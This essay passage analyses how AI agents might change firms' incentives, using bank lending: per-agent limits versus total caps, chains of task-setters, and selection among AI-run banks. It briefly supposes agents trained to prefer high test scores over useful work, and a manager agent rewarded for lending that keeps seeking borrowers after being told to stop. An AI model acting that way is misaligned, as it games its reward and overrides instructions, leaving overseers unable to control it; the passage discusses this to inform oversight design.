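An AI agent normally has no career or private fortune to advance. It doesn't approve bad loans for a bonus, buy a rival company to become more important, or pursue growth to win promotions, so this source of waste and fraud disappears. But employees' divided interests also restrained firms. An agent without a private life may carry out a harmful plan as faithfully as a good one, so the firm's objective matters more. The agent may also have picked up unwanted habits in training, like the agents in Pinter's model that preferred a high test score to useful work.

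Finally, a company can withdraw an AI agent's permissions within seconds. A bank that reaches its lending target in October has to pay its underwriters until December or dismiss them, so its managers have a reason to find them more borrowers. If the bank rents AI agents by the hour instead, it can leave them idle at almost no cost, which makes it easier to stop lending once it reaches its target. If it has bought its own computers, however, it has much the same reason to keep them busy as it had with its staff.

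### Who sets the tasks

Limits on each agent, like the underwriter's limits on each file, don't limit the bank's total lending if a person or another agent can keep starting more agents. Suppose every lending agent has to stop after ten loans of £50,000. When the target rises from £600 million to £720 million, whoever hands out the work starts 1,440 agents instead of 1,200, and each obeys its limit. A cap on total lending would work better, as long as the agent or person who sets the tasks can't raise it.

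The task-setter's job might be bounded too. A manager agent could be told to reach £720 million by December and then shut down. But somebody has to write January's instructions, and if another agent does that, somebody has to give that agent a reason to. This chain eventually leads to the people in charge, who may decide that the bank is big enough or may always want more. If they always want more, the limits further down the chain affect how the bank lends but have little effect on how much it lends.

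Training can also give an agent an unbounded objective. If a developer rewarded a manager agent for every extra pound of lending, as the New England bonus formula rewarded loan officers, the agent might keep looking for borrowers after its instructions told it to stop. The New England bank's managers could read the bonus formula and change it. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its inner workings, so people overseeing the agent would have to watch what it did when it reached a target early.

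If nobody in the chain, from the directors down to the newest agent, has an unbounded objective, the only remaining source of unbounded optimization is selection among banks, which AI could make much faster. A bank of AI agents can staff a new branch with exact copies, so the habits that made it successful spread as it grows, and it may also grow far more quickly. If one type of bank doubled in size every year while its rivals grew by 50 per cent, it would go from 1 per cent of the market to half in only 16 years, rather than the centuries it would take with a two-point advantage in annual growth.

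However, selection can only act on differences between firms, and banks that rent the same model may differ only in the instructions they give it. A bank that tells the model to stop at £600 million would then fall behind one that sets no limit, and its managers could copy the other bank's instructions in an afternoon.
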